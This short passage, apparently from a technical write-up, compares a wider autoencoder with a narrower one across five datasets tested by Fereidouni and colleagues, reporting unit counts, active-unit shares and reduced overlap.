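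The wider autoencoder had less overlap on all five datasets that Fereidouni and colleagues tested. It had four times as many units but slightly fewer active ones (93 compared with 116), so the share of active units fell from about 0.7% to 0.14%. Since the number of active units hardly changed, most of the improvement probably came from the larger total number of units.
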